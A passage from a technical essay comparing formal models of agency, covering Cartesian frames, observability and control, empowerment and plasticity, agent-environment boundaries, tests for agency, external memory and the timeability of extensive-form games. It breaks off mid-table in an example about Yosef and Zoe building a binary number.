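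The proof also shows that an agent cannot observe a fact it can influence in even one column, which is a stronger result than the theorem. Suppose the sighted traveller gets a plane that can make it rain on a sunny day by seeding clouds. This adds a row with the world ur in both columns. The traveller still doesn't control rain, since no option prevents it in the rainy column, but can no longer observe rain either, because the sunny column now contains both rainy and dry worlds. Adding conditional policies would not help, because the missing policy would have to seed the clouds only if it stays dry, and seeding makes it rain. At best, the traveller could observe whether it would have rained without seeding, and only if the worlds included that fact.

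If a fact S is both observable and ensurable, it must hold in every world of the frame. Because S is ensurable, some row lies entirely inside S, so every column contains a world in S. Observability then puts the whole of each column inside S. For example, the sighted traveller can ensure staying dry but could also get wet, so staying dry is not observable, however good the view of the sky. Conversely, an agent with at least one option can trivially observe and ensure any fact that holds in every world.

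### An agent that controls everything

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also considers an agent that chooses both the weather and whether to carry an umbrella. This agent's frame has four rows and one column.

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| umbrella, rain | ur |
| umbrella, sun | us |
| no umbrella, rain | nr |
| no umbrella, sun | ns |

This agent controls 14 of the 16 possible facts and observes only the other two, the one that is always true and the one that is never true. The bystander with one option observes all 16 facts and controls none.

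Garrabrant concedes that this is counterintuitive, since one might expect an all-powerful agent to be all-seeing too. He replies that an agent with so many options could use them to falsify whatever it was trying to condition on. This reply makes sense if we separate observing from knowing. In a POMDP, an agent whose action is certain to bring rain assigns rain probability 1 before it receives any signal. A frame has no belief state to record such knowledge. So the theorem implies that agents can't make a choice depend on a fact that the same choice settles, but it leaves open whether they know that fact.

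### Witsenhausen's model

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen imposed a similar restriction in a 1971 model of how information is distributed among decision-makers. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) adapts the model to games. The adapted model has a set of agents, each of whom makes one decision, and a set of states of Nature, but no game tree. A configuration consists of a state of Nature and a decision for every agent. Each agent has an information field, which is the collection of events (sets of configurations) whose truth or falsity the agent learns before deciding. An agent's strategy assigns a decision to every configuration, but the decision may depend only on events in that agent's field.

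The restriction is called absence of self-information. If only an agent's own decision changes, while Nature and everyone else's decisions stay fixed, no event in that agent's field may change between true and false. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) makes this part of the model's definition. Heymann and colleagues call it a "clear minimal axiomatic requirement" for avoiding paradoxes, but also derive it from a condition they call playability. A model is playable if, for every combination of strategies and every state of Nature, there is exactly one configuration in which every agent follows its strategy.

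To see why playability rules out self-information, suppose an agent decides whether a lamp is on and its information includes the lamp's state.

| Strategy | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|
| On regardless | on |
| Off regardless | off |
| On if the lamp is on, off if it is off | on, off |
| Off if the lamp is on, on if it is off | none |

The third strategy has two consistent outcomes and the fourth has none, so the model is not playable. Heymann and colleagues' proof uses a strategy like the third, and Garrabrant's uses an option like the fourth.

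A frame assigns exactly one world to each pair of options, which amounts to assuming playability. Garrabrant's theorem therefore differs less than it seems from Witsenhausen's restriction, which is usually an axiom. Witsenhausen's model takes information as basic, so the modeller has to exclude impossible kinds of information. These never arise in a frame, because it takes options as basic and defines observation in terms of them.

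Absence of self-information does not guarantee playability. Suppose Alice learns Bob's decision before making hers, and Bob learns Alice's before making his. Neither has information about their own decision when the other's is held fixed. But if Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, no pair of decisions is consistent with both strategies. Heymann and colleagues prove that in a playable model, an agent cannot change what it learns by changing its strategy, even through its effects on other agents. This result is closer to Garrabrant's result about columns than absence of self-information is. The rows are the agent's strategies, and each column is a state of Nature together with a strategy for every other agent.

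A playable model can still be impossible to carry out. In one of Heymann and colleagues' examples, Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a table with their eyes closed. Each extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap and can use it in their strategy. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent outcome, yet nobody can go first, because each person's information depends on what the other two do. Witsenhausen excluded such cases with a further condition, causality, which requires an order of play in which no agent's information depends on later decisions (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*). Every causal model is playable, but the clapping game shows that a playable model need not be causal.

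### A limit in bits

Garrabrant's theorem concerns whole facts, but an agent may partly control a lamp and also learn something by looking at it. Abel and colleagues measure both kinds of influence in bits. For a particular agent in a particular environment, empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the same measure in the other direction. Over a run of n steps in which each action precedes that step's observation, the two add up to the total information that the sequences share:

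I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

The last term counts only observations that came before each action. Massey and Massey proved this conservation law in 2005, and Abel and colleagues extended it to sequences that start and end at different times.

The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues define both agents and environments as rules that produce the next symbol from the history so far, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes the other's actions, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

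In frames, if an agent observes a fact that could turn out either way, the environment controls that fact, because some columns lie inside it and others outside. But the environment can also control a fact the agent doesn't observe, such as the weather faced by the blind traveller.

The conservation law limits how large empowerment and plasticity can be together. Take a window of observations from step a to step b and a window of actions from step c to step d. The shared information cannot exceed the uncertainty in either sequence, so

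empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{(b − a + 1) log₂|O|, (d − c + 1) log₂|A|}

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. Over ten steps with four observations and two actions, the limit is the smaller of 20 and 10 bits. In Abel and colleagues' printed theorem, the lengths are b − a and d − c, which is one step too few, because their windows include both endpoints. For a single step, the printed limit would be zero, yet a perfectly reliable switch carries one bit. Their proof does support the limit with the lengths corrected.

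Abel and colleagues illustrate the limit with a mouse in a row of rooms, where the lever has more influence over the light in each successive room. In a simplified version, the mouse chooses "on" or "off" at random. With some probability, this choice sets the light; otherwise, a coin toss does. The mouse's next action then copies the state of the light.

| How often the lamp obeys | Bits from action to lamp | Bits from lamp to next action |
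|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Always | 1 | 0 |

The lamp's one bit of uncertainty is split between the two columns. If the mouse fully controls the lamp, it already knows what it will see, so it learns nothing by looking.

The limit forces a trade-off only on agents that have reached it. A mouse that ignores the lamp in a room where the lever is disconnected has no empowerment and no plasticity. It could increase its plasticity by attending to the lamp, without giving up any control. The limit also applies only when both quantities use the same pair of windows, so an agent can alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

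This measure gives the same result as Garrabrant's definition for the all-powerful agent. That agent's environment is deterministic, and Abel and colleagues show that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its observations could not have been different given its actions. They admit that this looks puzzling. A person following a book's instructions has no plasticity if the text could not have been different. They suggest measuring the effect on the agent's beliefs or memory instead, since even a deterministic environment can seem random to an agent that forgets.

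The two accounts differ on the bystander, which observes every fact by Garrabrant's definition but has zero plasticity because its action never varies. Plasticity is closer here to the ordinary meaning of "observe", since it requires the agent's observations to affect what it does.

### Maximising plasticity

Lucas and Precup derive a Bellman equation for finding policies with high plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Here the reward is the information that the new state s′ carries into the next action a′, given the previous state s and action a:

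V(s, a) = max E[log₂(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over policies π, q is the average probability of a′ across the possible new states, and γ is the discount factor. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is between 0 and 1. Each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates of V to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge. They also prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal.

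Under a deterministic policy, the reward reduces to the uncertainty about a′ before s′ is known. An agent that maximises plasticity therefore seeks situations where the next state is hard to predict, and responds differently to different states. On the five-lane road, a driver who goes straight in the middle lane may end up in any of three lanes with equal probability. The driver gets log₂3, or 1.58 bits, by assigning a different action to each lane. A driver in an outer lane who steers towards the edge stays in that lane regardless of the wind, and gets zero bits. Lucas and Precup found that steering towards the edge had the lowest value.

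Lucas and Precup also tested a grid with two rooms. In one, every action moves the agent to a random square, and in the other it can choose where to go. The agent chose the random room. In a problem with two states and two actions, the learned policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Both results fit the trade-off, although they designed the smaller problem to separate the two quantities. They acknowledge that the equation doesn't exactly match the directed-information definition, because policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity.

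### A thermostat, a hand and a water tank

A thermostat reads the temperature at one time and sets it at a later time, so it seems to refute Garrabrant's theorem only if the difference in time is ignored. For example, it might read the temperature at noon and then run the heater or leave it off, which determines whether the room is warm or cold at one o'clock.

| | Cold at noon | Warm at noon |
|---|---|---|
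| Heat | cold, then warm | warm, then warm |
| Don't heat | cold, then cold | warm, then cold |
| Heat only if cold | cold, then warm | warm, then cold |
| Heat only if warm | cold, then cold | warm, then warm |

The thermostat observes the noon temperature and controls the one o'clock temperature. Without the times, "the room is warm" does not specify a set of possible worlds, because in some worlds the room is warm at one time and cold at the other.

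At one o'clock the thermostat reads the temperature again, and the reading now depends on what the thermostat did at noon. Witsenhausen's model assigns the noon and one o'clock decisions to two agents, and the later agent may have information about the earlier decision. A frame whose options cover both decisions has only one agent, so the one o'clock temperature is unobservable even though the thermostat responds to it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* similarly explains that an agent whose options cover a whole year observes only what it can condition on at the start.

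The one o'clock reading counts towards directed information in both directions, as a result of the noon action and as an influence on the next one. If the heater were perfectly reliable, the thermostat's last action would determine the reading, so the reading would add no plasticity. In practice, open windows and cold nights also affect the room, so the thermostat needs a thermometer.

A person watching their own hand sees where it was a moment ago and affects where it will be a moment later, although moving and seeing appear to happen at once. They can lower the hand after seeing that it is up, but they can't make its position at noon depend on its position at noon.

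By looking, the person mainly learns whether the hand obeyed, which they don't control. The result is usually no surprise, but it matters if the hand is numb. If they can discover the numbness only by trying to move the hand, it is not observable in Garrabrant's strict sense, just as rain is not observable to a traveller who can choose to stay in bed before opening the curtains. A POMDP needs no special treatment for this case, because each observation follows an action and can influence only later actions.

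Control theory uses the words differently. Rudolf Kalman introduced controllability and observability around 1960 for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings it to any chosen state in a finite time. It is observable if the inputs and outputs over a finite time determine the starting state. A tank with a pump and a gauge has both properties:

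x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t), y(t) = x(t)

Here x is the water level, u is the amount pumped in (negative if pumped out) and y is the gauge reading. In *Controllability and Observability*, Gilbert (1963) proved that any linear system can be partitioned into four possible subsystems, which are controllable and observable, only controllable, only observable, or neither. For example, a tank might have a pump but no gauge, or a gauge but no pump.

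The apparent conflict with Garrabrant's theorem disappears when the level is indexed by time. The gauge shows the starting level x(0), which pumping cannot change, and the pump affects x(1). Kalman's definition of controllability is also weaker, because it allows the inputs to depend on the starting state. Suppose the level starts at either 3 or 7 and the target is 5. The agent must input +2 if the level starts at 3 and −2 if it starts at 7, so without a gauge it has no single option that guarantees a level of 5. With a gauge, it can ensure a level of 5 by pumping in 5 − y(0) and prevent it by pumping in 6 − y(0). In Garrabrant's sense, the agent controls whether x(1) is 5 only because it can observe x(0).

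## What changes when the boundary of the agent is moved

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explain that this rule usually puts the agent-environment boundary inside the body. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are part of its environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Rewards also count as external, even though the body presumably computes them. The rule concerns control, so the agent may still know a great deal about its environment.

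The numb hand is clearly outside the agent, because its owner can choose to try to raise it but can't choose whether it rises. In other cases, the rule allows more than one boundary. Suppose a delivery robot has one program that picks a destination and another that sets the motor voltages to get there. Each program can set its own output freely and has the other in its environment, so a modeller can treat either program as the agent, or both together.

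### When the best policy depends on the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a program that learns to play video games and shrinks each screen image before estimating how good each action is. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the optimal values it is meant to learn are generally different, because an agent that includes the shrinking can base its choices on the full image, while one that doesn't can use only the small image.

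Moving the boundary can even make a random game deterministic. A computer game usually gets its chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a stored value. If we draw the boundary at the screen, the agent can't see the generator, and the game is random. If we count the display as part of the agent, the agent's input is the machine's entire memory, including the generator, so the game is deterministic. We can rewrite any random environment as a deterministic one by choosing all the random numbers at the start and including them in the initial state. The columns of a Cartesian frame built from a POMDP similarly fix chance events in advance.

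Suppose a player goes to one of two tables and then calls a simulated coin toss. The coin lands heads nine times out of ten at table A and half the time at table B.

| What the agent's input includes | Best policy | Chance of winning with the best policy | Chance of winning by always calling heads at table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen only | Go to A and call heads | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The screen and the generator | Go to either table and call the side that will come up | 1 | 0.5 |

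Moving the boundary changes the best policy and its expected reward, but not the expected reward of a fixed policy. Jiang points out that one can estimate that reward by running the fixed policy many times, without deciding where the boundary is.

An agent that can read the generator wins at either table, so it has no reason to prefer table A, and its choice can't guide a player who sees only the screen. Jiang constructs an extreme case in which demonstrations by an optimal policy are useless to a learner that receives less information. This matters in practice because researchers have trained neural networks to imitate game-playing planners, which often work by copying the machine's memory, including the generator.

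Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The only estimate available to the learner is 0.5 for both. The Bellman error is the gap between the estimated value and the value calculated by looking one step ahead, which in a one-step problem is the expected reward. If the state distinguishes the two situations, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each, and the mean squared Bellman error is 0.25. If it doesn't, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected reward is 0.5 and the Bellman error is zero. The learner makes the same estimate from the same data under both definitions of the state.

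The boundary also affects what theorists can prove about the learner. A standard guarantee is

expected reward ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here v* is the best achievable expected reward, ε is the error due to limited data, ε′ is the mean squared error of the best available estimate, and C measures how well the data cover the possible actions. In the example, v* is 0.5, C is 1 and ε is 0. If the state doesn't distinguish the two situations, ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If the state does distinguish them, ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to −0.5, although the agent has only one action and so can't choose a worse one.

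Sutton and Barto had already given examples in which no amount of ordinary data reveals the Bellman error of an estimate. Jiang finds this obvious, since boundaries that give different errors can produce the same data. One could measure the error by returning to a state and observing what happens again, but what counts as the same state depends on the boundary. For example, restoring the machine's memory repeats the same coin toss, while replaying the same visible moves can produce a new toss.

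Jiang also shows how to avoid the problem by making the assumptions refer only to estimates the learner can represent, averaged over data it could collect by acting normally. The guarantee in the example is then 0.5 under either boundary. Jiang does not recommend giving up the older kind of proof, which is easier to work with.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

One can move the agent's boundary in a Cartesian frame by applying an explicit operation to the matrix. Externalising a fact transfers control over it from the agent to the environment, and internalising a fact brings it under the agent's control. Neither operation changes the set of possible worlds.

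Rohin Shah illustrates this with Alice, who chooses whether to cook or eat out and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. Suppose she can cook curry or soup, or go out for pizza or noodles, and nothing can interfere with her choice. Her frame has four rows and one column. We can externalise the choice between cooking and eating out in three steps:

1. Group Alice's options according to what they settle about the fact, putting two options together if they agree about it in every column. Curry and soup form one group, and pizza and noodles form the other.
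2. Let the environment choose the group, in addition to whatever it chose before.
3. Let the agent choose one option from each group in advance.

| | Cook | Eat out |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, pizza | curry | pizza |
| Curry, noodles | curry | noodles |
| Soup, pizza | soup | pizza |
| Soup, noodles | soup | noodles |

The agent in this frame is the part of Alice that carries out a decision already made. It can observe whether she is cooking but can no longer control whether she does, and its matrix has the same pattern as the sighted traveller's. Garrabrant classes this agent as a subagent of Alice and uses the same operation to represent time, externalising the choices an agent has already made.

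Internalising follows the same steps with the agent and environment swapped. If we internalise the choice between cooking and eating out in the matrix above, the agent chooses one of the two columns as well as one of the four rows. This gives eight options and a single column. Half of the options are duplicates, and removing them restores Alice's original frame.

The two operations are not always inverses, however. We can see this by starting with the traveller who cannot see the weather.

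| Starting frame | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind traveller | Externalise rain | Blind traveller |
| Blind traveller | Internalise rain | Agent that chooses both the weather and the umbrella |
| Agent that chooses both | Externalise rain | Sighted traveller |
| Blind traveller | Externalise carrying the umbrella | Bystander |

Externalising rain has no effect on the blind traveller, who already had no control over it. If we then internalise rain, the traveller gains the ability to choose whether it rains.

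In the opposite order, the blind traveller gains control of the weather and then loses it, but keeps a separate choice for each kind of weather and so becomes the sighted traveller. A traveller who was already sighted ends with the original frame. By one of Garrabrant's definitions, a fact is observable exactly when internalising it and then externalising it gives back the original frame, ignoring duplicates. An agent that lacked some of the conditional policies gains them, as it does when it is split by case and recombined.

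These operations relate one boundary to another, but they don't determine which boundary to use. Shah gives a frame in which the agent is the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does and cool if neither does. Shah thinks nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, but the definition of a frame allows it.

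### Is the choice arbitrary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on choices made by whoever describes it. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, which is not the same thing as a Cartesian frame. Their definition, adapted from Barandiaran and co-authors, requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on an arbitrary choice.

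They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. They also cite Jiang's work as evidence that important properties of an agent change with its boundary. The proposition they cite is about whether data can verify a theoretical assumption, but Jiang separately lists the optimal policy and the Bellman error among the quantities that depend on the boundary, so the claim holds.

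The second condition separates a bird flapping its wings from a wall falling over when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding where an action originates requires a causal model, and that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Goals are too easy to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. An observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

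Finally, a policy that assigns a fixed action to each input is adaptive if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing the rule that connects inputs to actions. Since each of the four conditions depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work.

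As the examples show, there are often several plausible boundaries, but the choice between them isn't arbitrary. In Bohr's example, the boundary depends on what the person is doing. Someone feeling their way through a dark room with a stick is using it almost as a limb, while someone looking at the stick is treating it as an object. In the coin game, if we draw the boundary so that the agent has access to the generator, we predict that a player at the screen can win every time, when the best they can do is 0.9. The signals that reach the player rule out this boundary, at least for predicting how well the player can do.

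The conclusion is also stronger than the premises. Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of action in some cases, and their claim about adaptivity covers only "many" systems. Some systems could still be agents in every plausible reference frame, as a person probably is, and others in none. Abel and colleagues say they don't know which principles for choosing a reference frame are defensible. One principle they mention, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

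The point about goals is the hardest to answer, because a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. But besides watching the system behave, an observer can change its circumstances or look inside it.

### Tests for finding an agent

Kenton and co-authors take the first approach in *Discovering Agents* (2023). They test whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, but an engineer who knew about the wiring would have built the thermostat to do the opposite. So the thermostat passes only if the test includes the process that created it. Biehl and Virgo note in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) that Kenton and co-authors' definition includes this process.

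Kenton and co-authors accept that their result depends on "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model" (quoted by Abel and colleagues). A modeller who treats the thermostat's rule as fixed could miss an agent that they would find by including the engineer's decision. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, however, whether something counts as an agent depends on how the system responds to changes.

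Biehl and Virgo look inside the system instead. They consider a machine that receives inputs, updates its internal state, possibly at random, and produces an output determined by that state. One can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if there is a way to assign a belief state to each of its internal states that meets two conditions:

- After any input that the POMDP allows, the machine's new internal state must correspond to the belief given by Bayes' rule.
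- In every internal state, the machine's output must be the optimal action for the corresponding belief.

The counter from the tiger problem meets both conditions. Its five states, from −2 to 2, correspond to beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. At −1, 0 or 1 the machine listens, and each sound moves the counter one step up or down, to exactly the belief that Bayes' rule requires. At 2 the machine opens the right-hand door, and at −2 the left-hand one. The counter then returns to 0, which is correct because the tiger has moved to a random door. This is the optimal long-run policy. The counter would fail the conditions if we took the machine's hearing to be 65 per cent accurate instead of 85, because both the beliefs and the optimal policy would be different.

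The interpretation depends only on the machine, so it would still hold if the machine were in a building with no tigers. Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not correct. Even a machine with no outputs can consistently believe that it influences a hidden state. They also require exact Bayesian updating, so a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule doesn't qualify.

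The conditions are easy to meet with a trivial POMDP. The broken thermostat meets them for a POMDP with one hidden state and a reward of 1 for setting the temperature to 20 degrees and 0 for anything else. Only one belief is possible, so it never needs updating, and the thermostat always takes the optimal action. If every action has a reward of zero, any machine of this kind qualifies. Looking inside the machine therefore limits which complicated goals and beliefs we can attribute to it, but doesn't exclude meaningless ones. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine together with a particular POMDP, so the same machine can belong to many agents.

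Their method doesn't find the boundary either. They assume someone has already separated the machine from the rest of the world, identified its inputs and outputs, and worked out how its internal state changes. Some models of embedded agents have no such boundary.

### Memory outside the agent

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other particular observation came earlier. The paper gives the example of a reader who folds down the corner of a page and so does not have to remember where they stopped. Seeing the folded page guarantees that the reader previously saw it unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete at least one observation from that history without losing any information about the next observation, because the artifact already implies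 the deleted one.

They then tested whether artifacts reduce the memory an agent needs. Their agents had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, where each square had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. An agent could see its own square and those around it, earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and then started again. In some versions it could also see a path. Martin and colleagues count an agent as using external memory if the same design needs more capacity to do as well without the path. They measured capacity by the number of weights the agent could learn. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 30 runs, for agents using a simple linear learning method.

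| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own fading trail visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights did about as well as one with 400 weights and no path. But Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights by cropping the image, so the smallest agent saw only 4 × 4 pixels, a quarter of the area of one square. The path may have helped this agent mainly by making up for its narrow view. Neural networks that saw the whole image gained less. One with three layers of 16 units scored 4,313 with the path visible and 3,658 without it.

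It is also doubtful whether the shortest path is a memory. The researchers drew it, so it shows a good route to the goal but not where the agent has been. Large geometric shapes, which don't mark a route, also helped. An agent with 256 weights that could see the shapes scored 7,657, while an agent with 400 weights and a blank grid scored 6,434.

The fading trail is a better test, because the agent creates it by moving. Average scores were higher with the trail at all five agent sizes, but the only statistically significant evidence of external memory was that the agent with 256 weights and a trail outperformed the agent with 400 weights and no trail. That comparison favours the trail, because without one, agents with 400 weights did worse than agents with 256. Compared with the 256-weight agent without a trail, the advantage of 757 was only about 1.4 standard errors. So the study shows that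 useful marks in the environment can replace some of an agent's capacity, but gives only weak evidence that an agent can use its own trail this way.

Sutton and Barto's rule puts the trail in the environment, since the agent can mark only the squares it visits and can't stop the marks from fading. If we counted the trail as part of the agent, its behaviour and total reward would be the same, but we would say it had a larger memory. An estimate of how much memory a task requires therefore depends on where we draw the boundary.

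Agents built from language models raise a similar question, because they combine a trained model with ordinary software that runs it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines the boundary between the two. The model produces text, while the software turns the text into actions, stores memories, enforces permissions and determines when the agent stops. Small changes to the format of the text passed between them can change the agent's behaviour considerably, and poor software can make a model appear less capable than it is. A test of such an agent measures the model and its software together, so the model must be tried with different software before the result can be attributed to the model alone.

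## Whether time is assumed or derived

The definition of a POMDP includes time, because the process advances in steps. An agent that remembers its observations can count them, so it knows how many steps have passed even if the observations carry no other information. The absent-minded driver's problem cannot arise for such an agent, because it would reach the second junction with a longer sequence of observations than it had at the first. Game trees and Cartesian frames assume less. A tree puts the moves on each path in order but doesn't specify when they happen, and a frame has no order.

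### Games that no clock can time

Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015) show in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* that players with a sense of time cannot play some game trees as drawn. In their example, a coin toss determines which of two players goes first. Each player in turn then guesses whether they went first, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Each player's two positions form a single information set, so every strategy has an expected payoff of 1/2. The game has perfect recall, since each player moves only once.

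Suppose the organisers toss the coin at time 0, ask one player at time 1 and ask the other at time 2. A player with a watch will guess correctly every time, which makes this a different game from the one in the tree. No other schedule works either, because the game has no exact timing. An exact timing gives every position a time at least one unit later than the position before it, and all positions in the same information set the same time. Here, player 1's time would have to be earlier than player 2's for the game to work when the coin lands heads, and later for it to work when the coin lands tails.

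The organisers could ask both players at the same time. But if the rules changed slightly, so that the second player could guess only when the first had guessed correctly, the organisers would have to wait for the first answer before asking the second player.

Jakobsen and colleagues give a quick test for whether a game has an exact timing. They shrink each information set to a single point and draw an arrow from one point to another whenever play can pass directly between them. The game has an exact timing if and only if the arrows never form a loop. In the coin game, arrows run both ways between the two players, so it has no exact timing. If player 1 moves only when the coin lands heads, the arrow from player 2 to player 1 disappears, and the organisers can always ask player 1 at time 1 and player 2 at time 2.

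Exact timing is independent of perfect recall. The player who goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again has imperfect recall, but both of the later positions can happen at time 2. The coin game has perfect recall but no exact timing. The absent-minded driver's problem fails both conditions, because one junction comes after the other but both would need the same time.

Random timing can hide most of the information about a player's position. Suppose the organisers pick a whole number i from 1 to 99, ask the first player at time i and ask the second at time i + 1. A player asked at time 1 must be first, and a player asked at time 100 must be second, but every time in between is equally likely for either. Each player's expected payoff falls from 1 to about 0.505. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that random timing can approximate every game as closely as we like, but some games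 then take an extremely long time. Let ε measure how much the timing may reveal about a player's position. For a tower of 2s of any height, 2^(2^(...^(1/ε))), some game needs at least that many units of time once ε is small enough. A tower of two 2s with 10 at the top, 2^(2^10), has 309 digits.

They conclude that a game without an exact timing can't model a real situation in which the players are aware of time. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) repeats their suggestion that timeability should be a common assumption, like perfect recall. The factored-observation games described earlier include this assumption, because every player can count their observations. The difficulty comes from placing several players on a shared timeline. From player 1's point of view alone, the coin game is a one-step POMDP whose hidden state is "first" or "second".

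### Different trees with the same table

The normal form discards even the order of moves. Suppose a shop decides whether to open, and a rival decides whether to cut its prices.

| | Rival cuts prices | Rival keeps prices |
|---|---|---|
| Open | price war | shared market |
| Stay out | no change | no change |

In one tree with this table, the rival sees the shop open and then sets its prices. In a second tree, the rival sets its prices without knowing whether the shop will open. The difference matters if a price war would hurt both of them. A rival that has seen the shop open would do better to leave its prices unchanged, so a threat to cut them is not credible. In the second tree, the rival might already have cut its prices, and a shop that expects this should stay out.

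Thompson (1952), in *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, identified four transformations that connect such trees:

- **Interchanging moves.** If one player moves straight after another without learning what the other did, the two moves can swap places.
- **Coalescing moves.** If a player makes two choices in a row, they can become one choice. Alice can choose among four meals instead of first deciding whether to cook.
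- **Adding a superfluous move.** A player can receive a choice at a point where it makes no difference, and that point can join an information set where the choice does matter. If the rival also sets prices when the shop stays out, and can't tell the two cases apart, the sequential tree becomes the simultaneous one.
- **Inflation and deflation.** Information sets can merge or split when the player's own earlier choices already distinguish the positions in them.

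These transformations preserve the reduced normal form. Thompson also proved the converse, that if two finite games share a reduced normal form, some finite sequence of these transformations turns one into the other. According to *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019), Kohlberg and Mertens extended the result to games with chance moves by adding two transformations, and argued that the transformations preserve all the strategic features of a game. But the transformations can change who knows what, as the shop example shows, and can remove perfect recall. Elmes and Reny pointed out that inflation and deflation cause this loss, and eliminated the need for them by modifying the superfluous-move rule.

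A table preserves more of the order if its cells contain the endpoints of the tree instead of payoffs. "Stay out" leads to one endpoint if the rival moves only after the shop opens, but to two endpoints with the same payoffs if the rival sets prices regardless. For games with perfect recall and no chance moves, Battigalli and colleagues prove that two trees share a table of endpoints, after merging duplicate strategies, exactly when interchanging and coalescing moves can turn one into the other. Such a table therefore determines everything about the tree except how one player's successive choices are divided into moves and the order in which players move when they don't know each other's choices. Battigalli and colleagues also note that players may care even about this order, since only the first mover has to worry about spies.

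A Cartesian frame is a table of this kind with worlds in its cells, so how much order it retains depends on how detailed the worlds are. Deleting duplicate rows also has a drawback. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider a game with four endpoints, w₁ to w₄, in which player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 chooses again. Player 1 has four strategies, but two stop immediately, so merging these leaves three.

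| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | w₁ | w₁ |
| Continue, then stop | w₂ | w₃ |
| Continue twice | w₂ | w₄ |

No tree has exactly this table as its full normal form. Player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has two, so each could have only one information set. Only two such trees have four endpoints. If player 1 went first, two of the three rows would each contain a single endpoint, but only one does. If player 2 went first, one column would contain a single endpoint, but neither does. Player 1's second decision was visible only in the duplicate row that the merging removed.

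### Yosef and Zoe

Garrabrant nevertheless hopes to recover some of the order from the table alone. Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020) makes a start with an example in which two people build a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Each sees the digits already chosen. This is Yosef's frame:

| Yosef's option | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
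|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
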